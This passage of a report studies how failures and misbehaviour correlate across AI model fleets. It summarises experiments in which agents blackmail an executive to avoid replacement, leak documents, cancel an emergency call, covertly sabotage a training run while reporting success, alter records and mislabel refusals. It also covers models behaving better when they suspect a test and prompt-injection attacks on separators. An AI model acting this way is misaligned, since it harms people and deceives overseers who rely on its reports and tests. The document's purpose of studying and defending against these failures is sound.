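An operator who wants to know how often the whole fleet will fail should use the unadjusted joint rate. In the example with easy and hard questions, adjusting for difficulty would correctly show no excess agreement between the two models, but both would still fail together on one question in ten. The common-cause share should likewise include tasks that are too hard for every model in the mix, because the whole fleet will fail on them, whatever the reason.

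Chen turns the unadjusted rate into a test that an operator can run before building a system to combine models. On the mathematics problems, the low end of the confidence interval for the all-wrong rate was 3.0%, so no method of choosing among the 67 models' answers is likely to be right more than 97.0% of the time, about 13 percentage points above the best single model. If that gain is worth less than the cost of running the extra models, the operator can skip building the system.

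To judge whether a different vendor would help, an operator needs the residual, which is how much more often the models fail together than task difficulty predicts. If models A and B fail together only because some tasks are hard, replacing B with an equally capable model C will change little, and a more capable model, a simpler task or a human reviewer is a better remedy. C may help if there are more shared failures than difficulty predicts.

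The operator can often make this comparison without choosing a baseline. It can run all three models on the same tasks and compare how often A and B both fail with how often A and C both fail. Both pairs face the same hard tasks, so if B and C are about equally accurate and the difference in joint failures is too large to be luck, the pair with fewer joint failures is the better choice.

Comparing current models with one another cannot distinguish a hard task from a flaw that they all share. If every developer trained on the same false web page, questions about its subject would look hard, although a person who knew the subject might find them easy. Human answers could expose such cases, but the analyst would have to decide whose answers to use.

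Numerical estimates provide some evidence of shared bias, because difficulty alone explains why errors are large but not why they go in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or 0.64–0.67 with methods that limit the influence of extreme values. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. Averaging all 15 models did not reduce their bias, but would have cut it nearly fourfold if their errors had been independent. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause. The models were small, so stronger ones may share less of this bias.

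### Choosing a mix with known answers

When models' errors are correlated, an operator choosing three models may not get the best three by picking the most accurate. A third strong model that repeats the first two models' mistakes may add less than a weaker one that makes different mistakes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that, for yes-or-no questions, picking the most accurate models is best when errors are independent, and shows that this stops being true when errors are correlated.

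One proposed method builds the set one model at a time. At each step, the operator adds the model whose answers provide the most new information about the correct answer, given the answers of the models already chosen. This requires a sample of tasks with known answers. On medical questions, general knowledge and film reviews, the method beat several alternatives that used the same number of models per question, including picking the most accurate models.

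Even a well-chosen set has a limit. Turkmen and colleagues calculate the lowest error rate that an endless supply of equally accurate models could reach with the best possible way of combining their answers:

lowest error rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

Here e is each model's error rate, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the earlier curve, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine whether each model errs. If each model is wrong 20% of the time, the limit on the combined answer's error rate is about 12% when ρ is 0.5 and about 5% when ρ is 0.25. Chen found that this type of statistical model predicted too few joint failures in large sets, so the real limit may be higher.

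The sample should include tasks that are difficult for the models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that models process problems most differently when they solve them and most similarly when they fail. A sample of easy tasks would therefore make a set of models look more varied than it is. The paper also warns against choosing models because their internal representations of inputs differ, since that difference is largely unrelated to whether their errors differ. It recommends comparing the models' outputs at each level of difficulty.

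### Comparing models without an answer key

Many operators have no large set of tasks with known answers, but the compression distance that Tieman and Markou developed needs only samples of each model's writing. Suppose two texts each compress to 600 bytes, and to 900 bytes when joined. The second text added 300 bytes, so the distance is 300/600, or 0.5. Two unrelated texts of the same compressed size would compress to about 1,200 bytes when joined, for a distance near 1.

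Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of their 38 models and calculated the distance between all 703 pairs of models. The raw distance was misleading because pairs that were further apart shared slightly more errors. Two models can look far apart merely because they use characters in different proportions. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes within each answer, which keeps the same bytes but destroys their order. They then measured the distance between the shuffled answers and kept only the part of the raw distance that the shuffled distance could not predict.

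Pairs of models that were further apart on the corrected distance tended to share fewer errors on the ten benchmarks. After controlling for accuracy and for similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation between distance and shared errors was −0.216, with a 95% interval of −0.309 to −0.122. The estimate was negative on all ten benchmarks, though the interval included zero on six. Excess agreement was about half as high among the most distant pairs as among the closest. When Tieman and Markou sorted the pairs by similarity of meaning instead, the two ends hardly differed (0.141 and 0.139), so an operator who chose models because they expressed different ideas would have gained almost nothing.

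The distance only weakly predicts how a particular pair will behave. A rank correlation of −0.216 corresponds to about 5% of the variation in rank that remains after the controls. The excess agreement may also partly reflect difficulty, because the baseline multiplies the two models' overall error rates. This matters less when comparing pairs, since all of them faced the same benchmarks. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a set of distant models makes better decisions, or whether the result holds for agents with tools and memory. For now, the distance is most useful for drawing up a shortlist, which the operator can test on its own tasks.

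### Training models to fail on different inputs

Developers may be able to train models that fail on different inputs. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied this mathematically for models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They asked whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all misjudge the same applicant.

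Models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes because of gaps in that data. Suppose a group of creditworthy applicants makes up 0.1% of the population. A dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group, in which case the data give no reason to approve them and every model trained on the dataset may reject them. Reducing the chance of such a gap to 1% takes about 4,600 people, and reducing it to 0.01% takes about 9,200. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data.

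Separate datasets make the errors independent. If three models learn from separate samples and each has a 10% chance of being wrong about a given applicant, all three are wrong 0.1% of the time. Cohen and colleagues use an earlier result to show that separation can help even when the total amount of data is fixed, because two models trained on separate halves can fail together less often than a single model trained on all the data fails in the worst case.

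Other mistakes come from the seed, a number that controls the random choices made during training. Cohen and colleagues consider replicable methods, which usually make the same predictions from different datasets if the seed stays the same. These methods can still produce variety when the seed changes. If the choice of dataset hardly matters once the seed is fixed, most errors must depend on the seed, so retraining with a new one gives the model another chance to be right.

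Let q be the chance that one training run gets an applicant wrong, and ρ the chance that two datasets with the same seed lead to different predictions. For q below one half, the chance that k runs on the same data all fail is at most:

(2q + √ρ)^k

This limit holds for at least a 1 − √ρ share of datasets. With q = 5%, ρ = 1% and three runs, the limit is 0.8% for at least 90% of datasets. But replicable methods need a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues recommend separate samples unless the developer wants replicability for another reason.

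These proofs assume yes-or-no decisions with one fixed right answer, so they don't directly predict how language models will behave, but they help explain why several models built on one base model can still fail together. Suppose half of all possible base models lead to a 20% chance of error on some input after further training, and the other half lead to none. Five models built on five separately trained base models would all fail on that input 0.001% of the time. Five models built on the same base model would all fail 0.016% of the time, sixteen times as often, even if their later training was independent. An operator that adapts one downloaded model in five ways therefore gets less protection than one that adapts five separately trained models.

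## Whether models from different developers misbehave in the same situations

Wrong answers are usually accidents, but an AI agent can also knowingly act against its operator's instructions or interests to pursue its own aim, which researchers call agentic misalignment. Mixing models from different developers gives little protection against this if the models misbehave in the same situations. Experiments in 2025 suggested that they do. Tests in 2026 found large differences between models, but also some misbehaviour that nearly all of them share.

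### A simulated company in 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on 16 models from at least six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each model played "Alex", an agent that read all the email of a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex was instructed to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that the company was changing course, that a new executive would replace Alex that day with a model with the opposite goal, and that the executive was having an affair. The experimenters tried to leave Alex no harmless way out. For example, the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the board could not be reached.

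The agent, Alex, could accept its replacement or threaten to expose the executive's affair. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In another scenario, a supposed rival company asked for confidential blueprints, and every model leaked them in at least some runs. In the most extreme scenario, which the experimenters call highly improbable, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the agent could cancel the emergency call. Seven of ten models cancelled it in more than half of their runs. When the experimenters removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, the models stopped blackmailing and leaked the blueprints only once.

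Anthropic argued that this consistency across developers pointed to a general risk from language-model agents, not a quirk of one company's training. Its argument is stronger because the experimenters had adjusted the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, so they had no particular reason to expect high rates of misbehavior from other developers' models.

However, the rates varied more than this conclusion suggests. GPT-4o blackmailed in 15% of runs, Qwen3-235B in 9%, and Llama 4 Maverick in none, though a small addition to the prompt raised Maverick's rate to 12%. Anthropic's own models ranged from 10% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 96% for Claude Opus 4. The details of the scenario also mattered. When the replacement model had the same goals as Alex, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed 86% of the time, but GPT-4.1 dropped from 80% to about zero. So although every major developer had a model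 that would misbehave in some scenario, the experiment did not show that their models would all misbehave in the same one.

### The gap that opened in 2026

A follow-up study in 2026 ran the three scenarios with 22 models from nine developers. It used up to five versions of the instructions, ranging from one that told the agent not to endanger people to one that told it every strategy was acceptable. It did not test every model on every combination of scenario and instructions.

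Five recent models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) misbehaved in at most 1% of runs under every condition they were tested in. With the ordinary instructions, DeepSeek V3.2 blackmailed in 94% of runs, leaked in 98% and cancelled the emergency call in all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates were 95%, 97% and 86%. Trends over time also differed between developers. OpenAI's blackmail rate fell from 91% for GPT-4.1 to zero for GPT-5.5, while DeepSeek's rose from 72% to 99% over four models.

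Other models misbehaved often in one scenario but rarely or never in another. Kimi K2.6 blackmailed in 71% of runs but cancelled the emergency call in only 4%. Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed but leaked documents in 49% of runs, so an operator who tested it only for blackmail would have judged it safe.

Research at Anthropic suggests why models might have behaved alike in 2025 and then diverged. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that the safety training of the Claude 4 models had a gap because it consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of an agent using tools. They think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about AIs that turn on people. To test this, they trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on new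 stories in which AIs behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Other developers train on much of the same text, so a similar gap in their safety training could produce similar misbehaviour until each of them closes it. Kutasov and colleagues experimented only on Claude models, and nobody has shown that the explanation holds elsewhere. If it does, developers can remove this shared cause of failure, but they will do so at different times, and a fleet with several suppliers will then contain some models that still have the problem.

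### How a whole fleet would act in one emergency

The follow-up's results for the emergency call show how much depends on the choice of model:

| Model | Runs in which it cancelled the call |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% |
| Ministral 8B | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |

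The follow-up did not estimate how alike the agents in a fleet would act. The estimate below is a new calculation from its published rates. Let p be a model's rate and m the average rate of all nine models. If someone picks a model at random and runs it once, the variance of the yes-or-no result is m(1 − m). The part of that variance that comes from differences between models is:

share between models = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

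Here m is 0.337, Var(p) is 0.165 and m(1 − m) is 0.223, so the share is about 74%. The other 26% is chance variation between runs of the same model. The follow-up also reports a rate of 91% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and including that model leaves the share at 74%.

The share is also the correlation between two agents in a uniform fleet whose model was picked at random from the nine. With a correlation of 0.74, a thousand agents are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, so the agents in a uniform fleet would mostly make the same choice in this emergency. About 860 of a thousand agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro would cancel the call, compared with about 40 on Kimi K2.6 and probably none on Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the operator divided the thousand agents equally among the nine models, about 337 would cancel it.

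An operator who knows nothing about the models and runs the whole fleet on one of them faces a one-in-three chance that at least 85% of the agents misbehave. Mixing the models makes it nearly certain that a third of the agents misbehave. If the exponent in Nardo's harm function is 2, mixing lowers the expected harm from 28% of the maximum to 11%. If the exponent is 0.5, mixing raises it from 43% to 58%. An exponent below 1 fits this emergency better, because one cancelled call can kill someone. If nine agents, one on each model, all had the power to cancel the call, DeepSeek V3.2 alone would make a cancellation almost certain.

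An operator who has seen the table can run the whole fleet on GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding any second model would not improve the outcome in this emergency, and adding most of them would make it worse.

### Secret sabotage and open interference

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports a search for new kinds of misbehaviour. In one scenario, the agent does research at an AI company. The team plans a training run that would remove a model's ability to withdraw its consent to experiments. The agent has objected, and the project leader has overruled it.

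Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work while presenting it as legitimate in 11 of its 20 runs. In one of these, it made the training ineffective, reported success and admitted the change only when the project leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, when it made a backup without permission and didn't mention it. The other ten models did nothing covert in 200 runs.

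Open interference was spread much more evenly across developers. Models from all six sometimes blocked or altered the work without permission but told the team what they had done. The counts ranged from 2 runs in 20 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered openly in 8 of the runs in which it did not act covertly. A team can reverse an open intervention more easily than a hidden one, but the operator still has a correlated failure if many agents halt the same kind of work at once.

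Two further tests almost reversed the ranking. In one, the founder of a failing company asked the agent to tidy up the company's files, which showed a suspicious payment to the founder. Lynch and colleagues counted the runs in which the agent altered records in a way that could hide evidence. Altering the records is mostly obedience to a harmful request rather than agentic misalignment, but a fleet operator would want to prevent both.

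In the other test, models acted as judges. Each read a record of a Claude model refusing an instruction on ethical grounds and had to label the refusal as compliant or non-compliant. The correct answer was always "non-compliant", but the judges had been told that developers would use that label to train such refusals away. The table shows how often seven of the models misbehaved:

| Model | Secret sabotage | Altered records | Wrong label |
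|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 5% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 15% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 65% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 30% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5% | 85% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0% | 100% | 12% |

The Claude models rarely altered records but usually gave the wrong label. In some of their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the model had refused, then objected to what the correct label would do. When the instructions said that the label "compliant" was the one to train against, Opus 4.8's error rate dropped from 74% to 3%. Lynch and colleagues chose records about AI welfare and surveillance, which Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Other records might have revealed the same tendency in other developers' models. A stricter definition of compliance also lowered the Claude models' error rates to between 7% and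 23%, partly because several declined to give a label.

These differences favour using models from different developers when one model checks another. Lynch and colleagues warn that an agent might sabotage a training run and that the judge reviewing it might stay silent because it shares the agent's objection. Going by these results, a judge from another developer would have been more reliable. However, the operator would have to choose a judge suited to the misbehaviour being checked, since a DeepSeek V4 agent checking whether a Kimi K2.6 agent had altered records might see nothing wrong with altering them.

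The published rates allow the same variance calculation for several kinds of misbehaviour:

| Misbehaviour | Models | Average rate | Share of variance between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail (2025) | 16 | 62% | 47% |
| Cancelling the emergency call (2026) | 9 | 34% | 74% |
| Altering records (2026) | 13 | 46% | 54% |
| Open interference (2026) | 12 | 37% | 10% |

With open interference, two copies of one model behaved barely more alike than two models from different developers, and part of the 10% is noise from the small number of runs. Most of these models might or might not intervene on a given occasion, so a uniform fleet and a mixed one would often behave similarly. With the emergency call, the outcome depends mostly on the choice of model. The table cannot show a trend because the sets of models differ from row to row. It does show that the consistency Anthropic reported in 2025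 varies with the behaviour as well as the date, so it is not a fixed property of language models.

### How far to trust a clean record

All these rates come from artificial scenarios, and a low rate may be due more to the test's design than to the model. Lynch and colleagues developed the sabotage scenario mainly by trial and error on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A version developed on GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3 might have produced covert sabotage in those models instead.

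The number of runs is also small. A model that sabotages its operator 10% of the time has a 12% chance of never doing so in 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues therefore say that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs but cannot rank the models. Luck could easily explain why one model misbehaves in one run and another in none, but not a difference of 11 runs to none.

Models may also have learned to pass the published scenarios. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, repeated the blackmail and leak scenarios with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and found no harmful action in 48 runs. They suggest that developers' training now makes models refuse these scenarios because they have been public for so long. Kutasov and colleagues confirm that Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the four models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios.

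Such training can hide a problem without removing it. In experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, Kutasov and colleagues found that the training lowered the measured rate but did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader audit. Anthropic did not use these scenarios to train its later models, so such training cannot directly explain their low rates. Publication does not make every model safe either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still misbehaved in nearly every run of the published blackmail scenario.

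A model may also behave well because it suspects a test. In 2025 Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real before acting. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. Anthropic withheld the full results of these scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because that model so often remarked that it was being tested, according to its system card (Anthropic's published account of its safety tests), as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

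Suspicion that a scenario is fake can affect a model's behavior even when the model does not mention it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed in the original scenario. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) found signs in the model's internal activity that it had classed the emails as fake before it began writing. When researchers suppressed this recognition, the model blackmailed in about 7% of runs, according to Lynch and colleagues.

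Part of the gap between developers may therefore come from how well their models recognise tests. This is unlikely to explain all of it, since 7% is still far below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95%, although the researchers may not have suppressed every trace of recognition. Suspecting a test does not always improve behaviour either. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that the sabotage scenario might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It acted covertly in 7 of those 12, and in 4 of the other 8.

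### Equal rates and overlapping situations

Two models that misbehave equally often may do so in different situations. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 workplace scenarios in which an agent is under pressure to reach a target and can do so by breaking a rule. In one, a clinical trial needs 50 patients but only 30 qualify. An agent changed the laboratory results of 25 others so that they would qualify.

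Li and colleagues later updated the test with 12 models from 2025 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs, while Grok 4.20 broke them in 62.8% of runs. GPT-5.5, which had a nearly perfect record in the follow-up to Anthropic's scenarios, broke rules in 21.2% of runs. Newer models broke rules more often than their predecessors in four product families and less often in five.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B each misbehaved in 43.8% of runs. Both would misbehave in about 44% of scenarios if they misbehaved in the same ones, and in about 19% if their misbehaviour were independent. The individual rates are compatible with either figure, so only a scenario-by-scenario comparison can show whether one model would behave well where the other misbehaves.

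A larger test suggests that some situations make models in general more likely to misbehave, much as some questions are hard for models in general. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, gave 21 models 1,396 everyday scenarios with no malicious user and no faulty equipment. No model did anything risky in 577 of them (41%), and the risky behaviour was concentrated in a small part of the rest. The 577 are weak evidence by themselves, because 21 independent models that each misbehaved in 4% of scenarios would leave about as many with no misbehaviour. The concentration is stronger evidence, and it suggests that operators could reduce correlated misbehaviour by keeping agents out of the situations where it is most likely, whichever models they use.

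*History Anchors* (2026) demonstrates a trigger for unsafe behavior that works across developers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each chose among four actions in 100 scenarios and never chose an unsafe one. After the same small change to each model's instructions, they chose unsafe actions in 91% to 98% of scenarios. These are four of the five models with nearly perfect records in the follow-up. An operator who split a fleet between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 would have had almost no safe agents under the changed instructions.

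### Adding a worse model to a good one

Suppose an operator runs its whole fleet on Claude Opus 4.7 and considers moving half of it to Gemini 3.1 Pro. In situations like those Li and colleagues tested, the move would raise the average rate of misbehaviour from about zero to about 22%. The operator would have to accept that increase to reduce the share of the fleet exposed to triggers that affect only the Claude model.

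With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running half of the fleet instead, the average rate in the same situations would be lower, at about 11%. But GPT-5.5 would have given no protection against the trigger in *History Anchors*, which affected it and Opus 4.7 almost equally. The trigger raised the share of scenarios in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was unsafe by only 14 percentage points, so this smaller model would have protected the fleet better than GPT-5.5, even though it and Opus 4.7 both come from Anthropic.

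## Varying prompts, tools and settings around one model

An operator with one good model may not want to add a worse one. It can instead run agents that share the same weights but differ in their instructions, tools, memory or sampling settings. This is cheaper than adding a second supplier, but any flaw in the weights remains in every agent. Variation helps only when the trigger of a failure depends on something the operator has varied.

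### Randomised memory in computer security

Computer security offers a precedent. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) pointed out that an attack written for one machine was likely to work on thousands of others running almost the same software. They proposed randomising details of a program that its users never notice, such as where it stores data in memory.

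Forrest and colleagues tried this against buffer overflow attacks, which exploit programs that reserve a fixed amount of memory for an input and never check the input's length. An input that is too long spills over and can replace a nearby stored address, which the program uses to find the code it will run next. The attacker has to know exactly how far away that stored address is. The researchers modified a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, to add random padding to each large reserved space. An existing attack on a Linux printing program then failed. The padding had eight possible sizes, so an attack that depended on one padded space would work on about one in eight machines instead of all of them. Operating systems later adopted a broader version, address space layout randomisation, which puts the parts of a program at unpredictable memory addresses.

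The padding works because the attack depends on an exact memory layout and the program does not. It does not protect against logic errors. For example, a program that lets in anyone who leaves the password blank will do so wherever its data sit in memory. Forrest and colleagues also expected little benefit against race conditions, in which two programs interfere with each other through a shared resource such as a file.

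In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues ran several variants of a program on the same input and watched for differences in behaviour. They designed the variants so that no single input could exploit them all. For example, if one variant uses only low memory addresses and another only high ones, any address an attacker supplies will be invalid in at least one of them. Co-author John Knight's experiment with Leveson had shown that separate teams make overlapping mistakes. Instead of relying on separate teams, this approach makes the variants differ by design, but the guarantee covers only the kind of attack the designers anticipated.

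### Separators that an attacker cannot predict

Agents face a similar attack called prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains an attacker's commands. Developers often put outside text between separators, such as brackets, and tell the model to ignore any commands inside them. An attacker who knows the separator can close the bracket early and write a command after it. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, therefore chose the separator at random for each request. If an attacker knows the list of n separators and guesses one, the chance of success is:

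1/n + (n − 1)/n × q

Here q is the chance that an attack works even when the attacker guesses the separator wrong. With 100 separators and q = 5%, the attacker succeeds 5.95% of the time. Adding separators can lower this toward 5% but not below it, because the remaining attacks don't depend on the separator. In a fleet of a thousand agents, a message that works with only one of the 100 separators would affect about ten agents, while one that works with any separator could affect all of them.

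A fixed list of separators can also leak. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026), one attack exposed the separators 46.7% of the time, and generating a new separator for every request stopped these leaks. Against another attack, which disguised its wording and claimed to be urgent, new separators cut the success rate from 88% to 38%, which is still too high for an operator to rely on them alone.

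Tieman and Markou draw a more general rule from ecology, that redundancy protects a system when its parts respond differently to the same disturbance. A thousand agents with different job titles give no protection against a forged invoice if they all read it the same way.

### Rewording the instructions

Rewording a prompt can change which answers a model gets wrong while hardly changing how many. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording the answer options turned 102 of a small model's wrong answers right and 149 of its right answers wrong, but its score fell by only 1.9 percentage points. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026), suppressing a single word in each mathematics question corrected 13.5% of a small Qwen model's answers and made 4.6% wrong.

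Larger systems are sensitive to wording too. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a Gemini model to label 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not. Three rewordings of the instructions, with the same rules and thresholds, changed 11% to 16% of the labels. Some of these labels might also have changed if the model had repeated the task with the original wording.

Changing the order of the evidence can also change a model's verdict. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had one model judge 300 claims five times, with the same passages in a different order each time. All five verdicts matched on only 200 claims. A majority vote was right on 196 claims, compared with 186 for a single reading. Voting across different orders therefore corrected some errors, but the vote was still wrong on 104 claims.

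Nogueira and colleagues compared prompts with other sources of variety by recording which tests each program failed. They gave models a plain request, a request to reason step by step, or a request for an unconventional solution. The table shows how much of the gain available from independent failures a majority vote of three programs achieved:

| What the operator varies | Same for all three programs | Not the same for all three |
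|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Model | 27% | 44% |

Changing the model made the most difference and changing the prompt made the least, but these prompts varied the style of work on the same problem. Prompts can do more when they direct the model to different parts of a problem. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), using twelve prompts, each for checking a different aspect of a proof, gave better results than repeating the best single prompt twelve times. Putting all twelve checks into one prompt did about as well as the ordinary prompt, so the improvement depended on the separate runs as well as the instructions.

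In one experiment, majority voting worked better with varied prompts than with varied models. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, had a model answer three interpretations of each yes-or-no question and took the majority answer. For GPT models, this vote scored on average 1.35 points below the best single interpretation, while a vote of three models on one interpretation scored 3.73 points below the best single model. For Llama models, the vote across interpretations scored 11.12 points above the best single interpretation, and the vote across models scored 10.53 points below the best single model.

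The comparison favoured varying interpretations over mixing models in two ways. The models in each mixed group came from one developer and were of unequal quality, so weaker models could outvote the best one. Llama 2 also scored under 10% on individual interpretations of one set of questions, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that many of its replies contained no clear yes or no, so voting may have mainly filled in missing answers. But about a third of a sample of those questions were ambiguous, and varying the interpretation is a sensible response to ambiguity.

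Shared instructions can also cause failures, as they did in Zinner's test, and they shifted misbehaviour rates in the 22-model follow-up to Anthropic's experiment. Having different people write the instructions for different groups of agents could confine a mistake to one group, unless the writers all worked from the same faulty policy.

### Temperature and personas

Temperature controls how often a model chooses a less likely word. Raising it makes agents' errors less alike when the model is nearly undecided, but does little when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose a model has two options and gives the wrong one a 99% chance at temperature 1. At temperature 1.5 the chance is still about 95.5%, so about 955 of a thousand agents would make the same mistake.

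*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) tested how much such settings widen the range of a model's writing. Models reviewed 742 books, up to ten times each, and the reviews were scored for how positive they were. Only 2.8% of books had an average score above 0.95 out of 1 in human reviews, compared with 82.1% in reviews by Llama 2's chat version. Asking Llama 2 to write each review as a particular person reduced this to 58.1%, but GPT-4 was still at 97.6% with the same instruction. High temperatures did not close the gap either, and at the most random setting only about half of Llama 2's reviews were readable enough to count.

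These models are old, and a narrow range of opinions is different from a shared failure. Still, the result suggests that an operator can't rely on random sampling or personas to remove a strong habit learned in training.

### Sixteen identical agents and two different ones

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, report that two diverse agents can match or beat sixteen identical ones. They tested teams on seven sets of questions, using three small models from Qwen, Meta and Mistral. Some agents had personas, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician. The teams either voted or debated:

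| What differs between agents | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones, voting | Agents needed, debating | Highest accuracy, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 | 65.5% |
| Personas | 8 | 12 | 66.0% |
| Models | 4 | 4 | 71.5% |
| Models and personas | 2 | 2 | 76.9% |

The two agents that matched sixteen differed in both model and persona. Personas alone raised the highest voting accuracy by only half a point, while different models raised it by six. Adding personas to different models raised it by another five points.

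The comparison doesn't show whether a mixed team would beat sixteen copies of the best model, because the figures for identical agents average the results of all three models. Yang and colleagues caution that the result may not extend to larger models or to agents that use tools over long tasks.

Their measurements also show why varied answers are a poor guide to how well a team performs. They used the similarity of the agents' texts to calculate an effective number of independent lines of reasoning. On one set of science questions, personas raised this number by 0.15 and accuracy by 0.2 points, while using different models raised the number by only 0.04 but accuracy by 2.5 points.

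Assigning roles to copies of one model has similar limits. In an earlier trial by Pavlíček and colleagues, copies acted as an advocate, a challenger and an auditor. They reached a firm verdict on 50 of 100 claims, and all 22 wrong verdicts were on claims that a single reading by the same model also got wrong. In the later study, an auditor from another model family did not make the verdicts more independent of the single reading, so changing the model does not guarantee independence either.

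Giving copies of one model different roles can remove mechanical faults. In *Three Roles, One Model* (2026), one copy summarised the task history and another corrected faulty tool calls. Badly formed calls fell from 17.8% to 9.5% of failures, and none of the remaining failures came from overlong histories. Total failures fell, but the share caused by reasoning and planning errors rose from 26.4% to 34.2%. The remaining failures are more likely to come from the model itself, and therefore to affect every copy.

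### Tools, memory and retrieved sources

Tools change what an agent can see and do, so varying them can make agents fail on different tasks even when rewording the prompt does not. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five agents that all ran GPT-4o on 300 software issues, with different prompts, workflows and tools. The best agent solved 147 issues and the five together solved 184, but all five solved only 52. The 116 issues that none solved were 76% of the best agent's failures. In Shi and Assunção's test of seven models, the equivalent figure was 55%, though the comparison is rough because the tests used different issues and models. A second run of the best agent might also have solved some of the 37 issues that only the other agents solved.

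Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks. Leaving aside overall differences in ability, they found an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varied more between agent programs than between models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that, across three models and three agent programs, the program explained 0.3% of the variation in success and the model 2.7%. These results need not contradict each other, because the 0.3% measures only differences in the overall success rate, and two programs can solve the same number of tasks while failing on different ones.

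Changing the agent program around a model can change how it gathers information. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), GPT-5.4 used its vision to read results 1% of the time in one agent program and 56% of the time in another, so a misleading chart would affect the two sets of agents very differently. But different agent programs may still lead to the same kind of mistake. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), misuse of information was the main cause of failure in all 21 combinations of models and agent programs studied, although their success rates ranged from 19% to 45%.

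Varying memory and retrieved sources matters most when the trigger is in the data. If half the agents check a supplier's bank details against the signed contract instead of the shared store, a forger has to alter both to mislead the whole fleet. Separate memories can also stop one agent's false note from misleading the rest. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "pseudo-diversity" for agents that lack such independence. In its example, five agents with the same model, prompt template and retrieved material may be less diverse than two agents with different models and independent evidence.

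### Fine-tuned variants of one base

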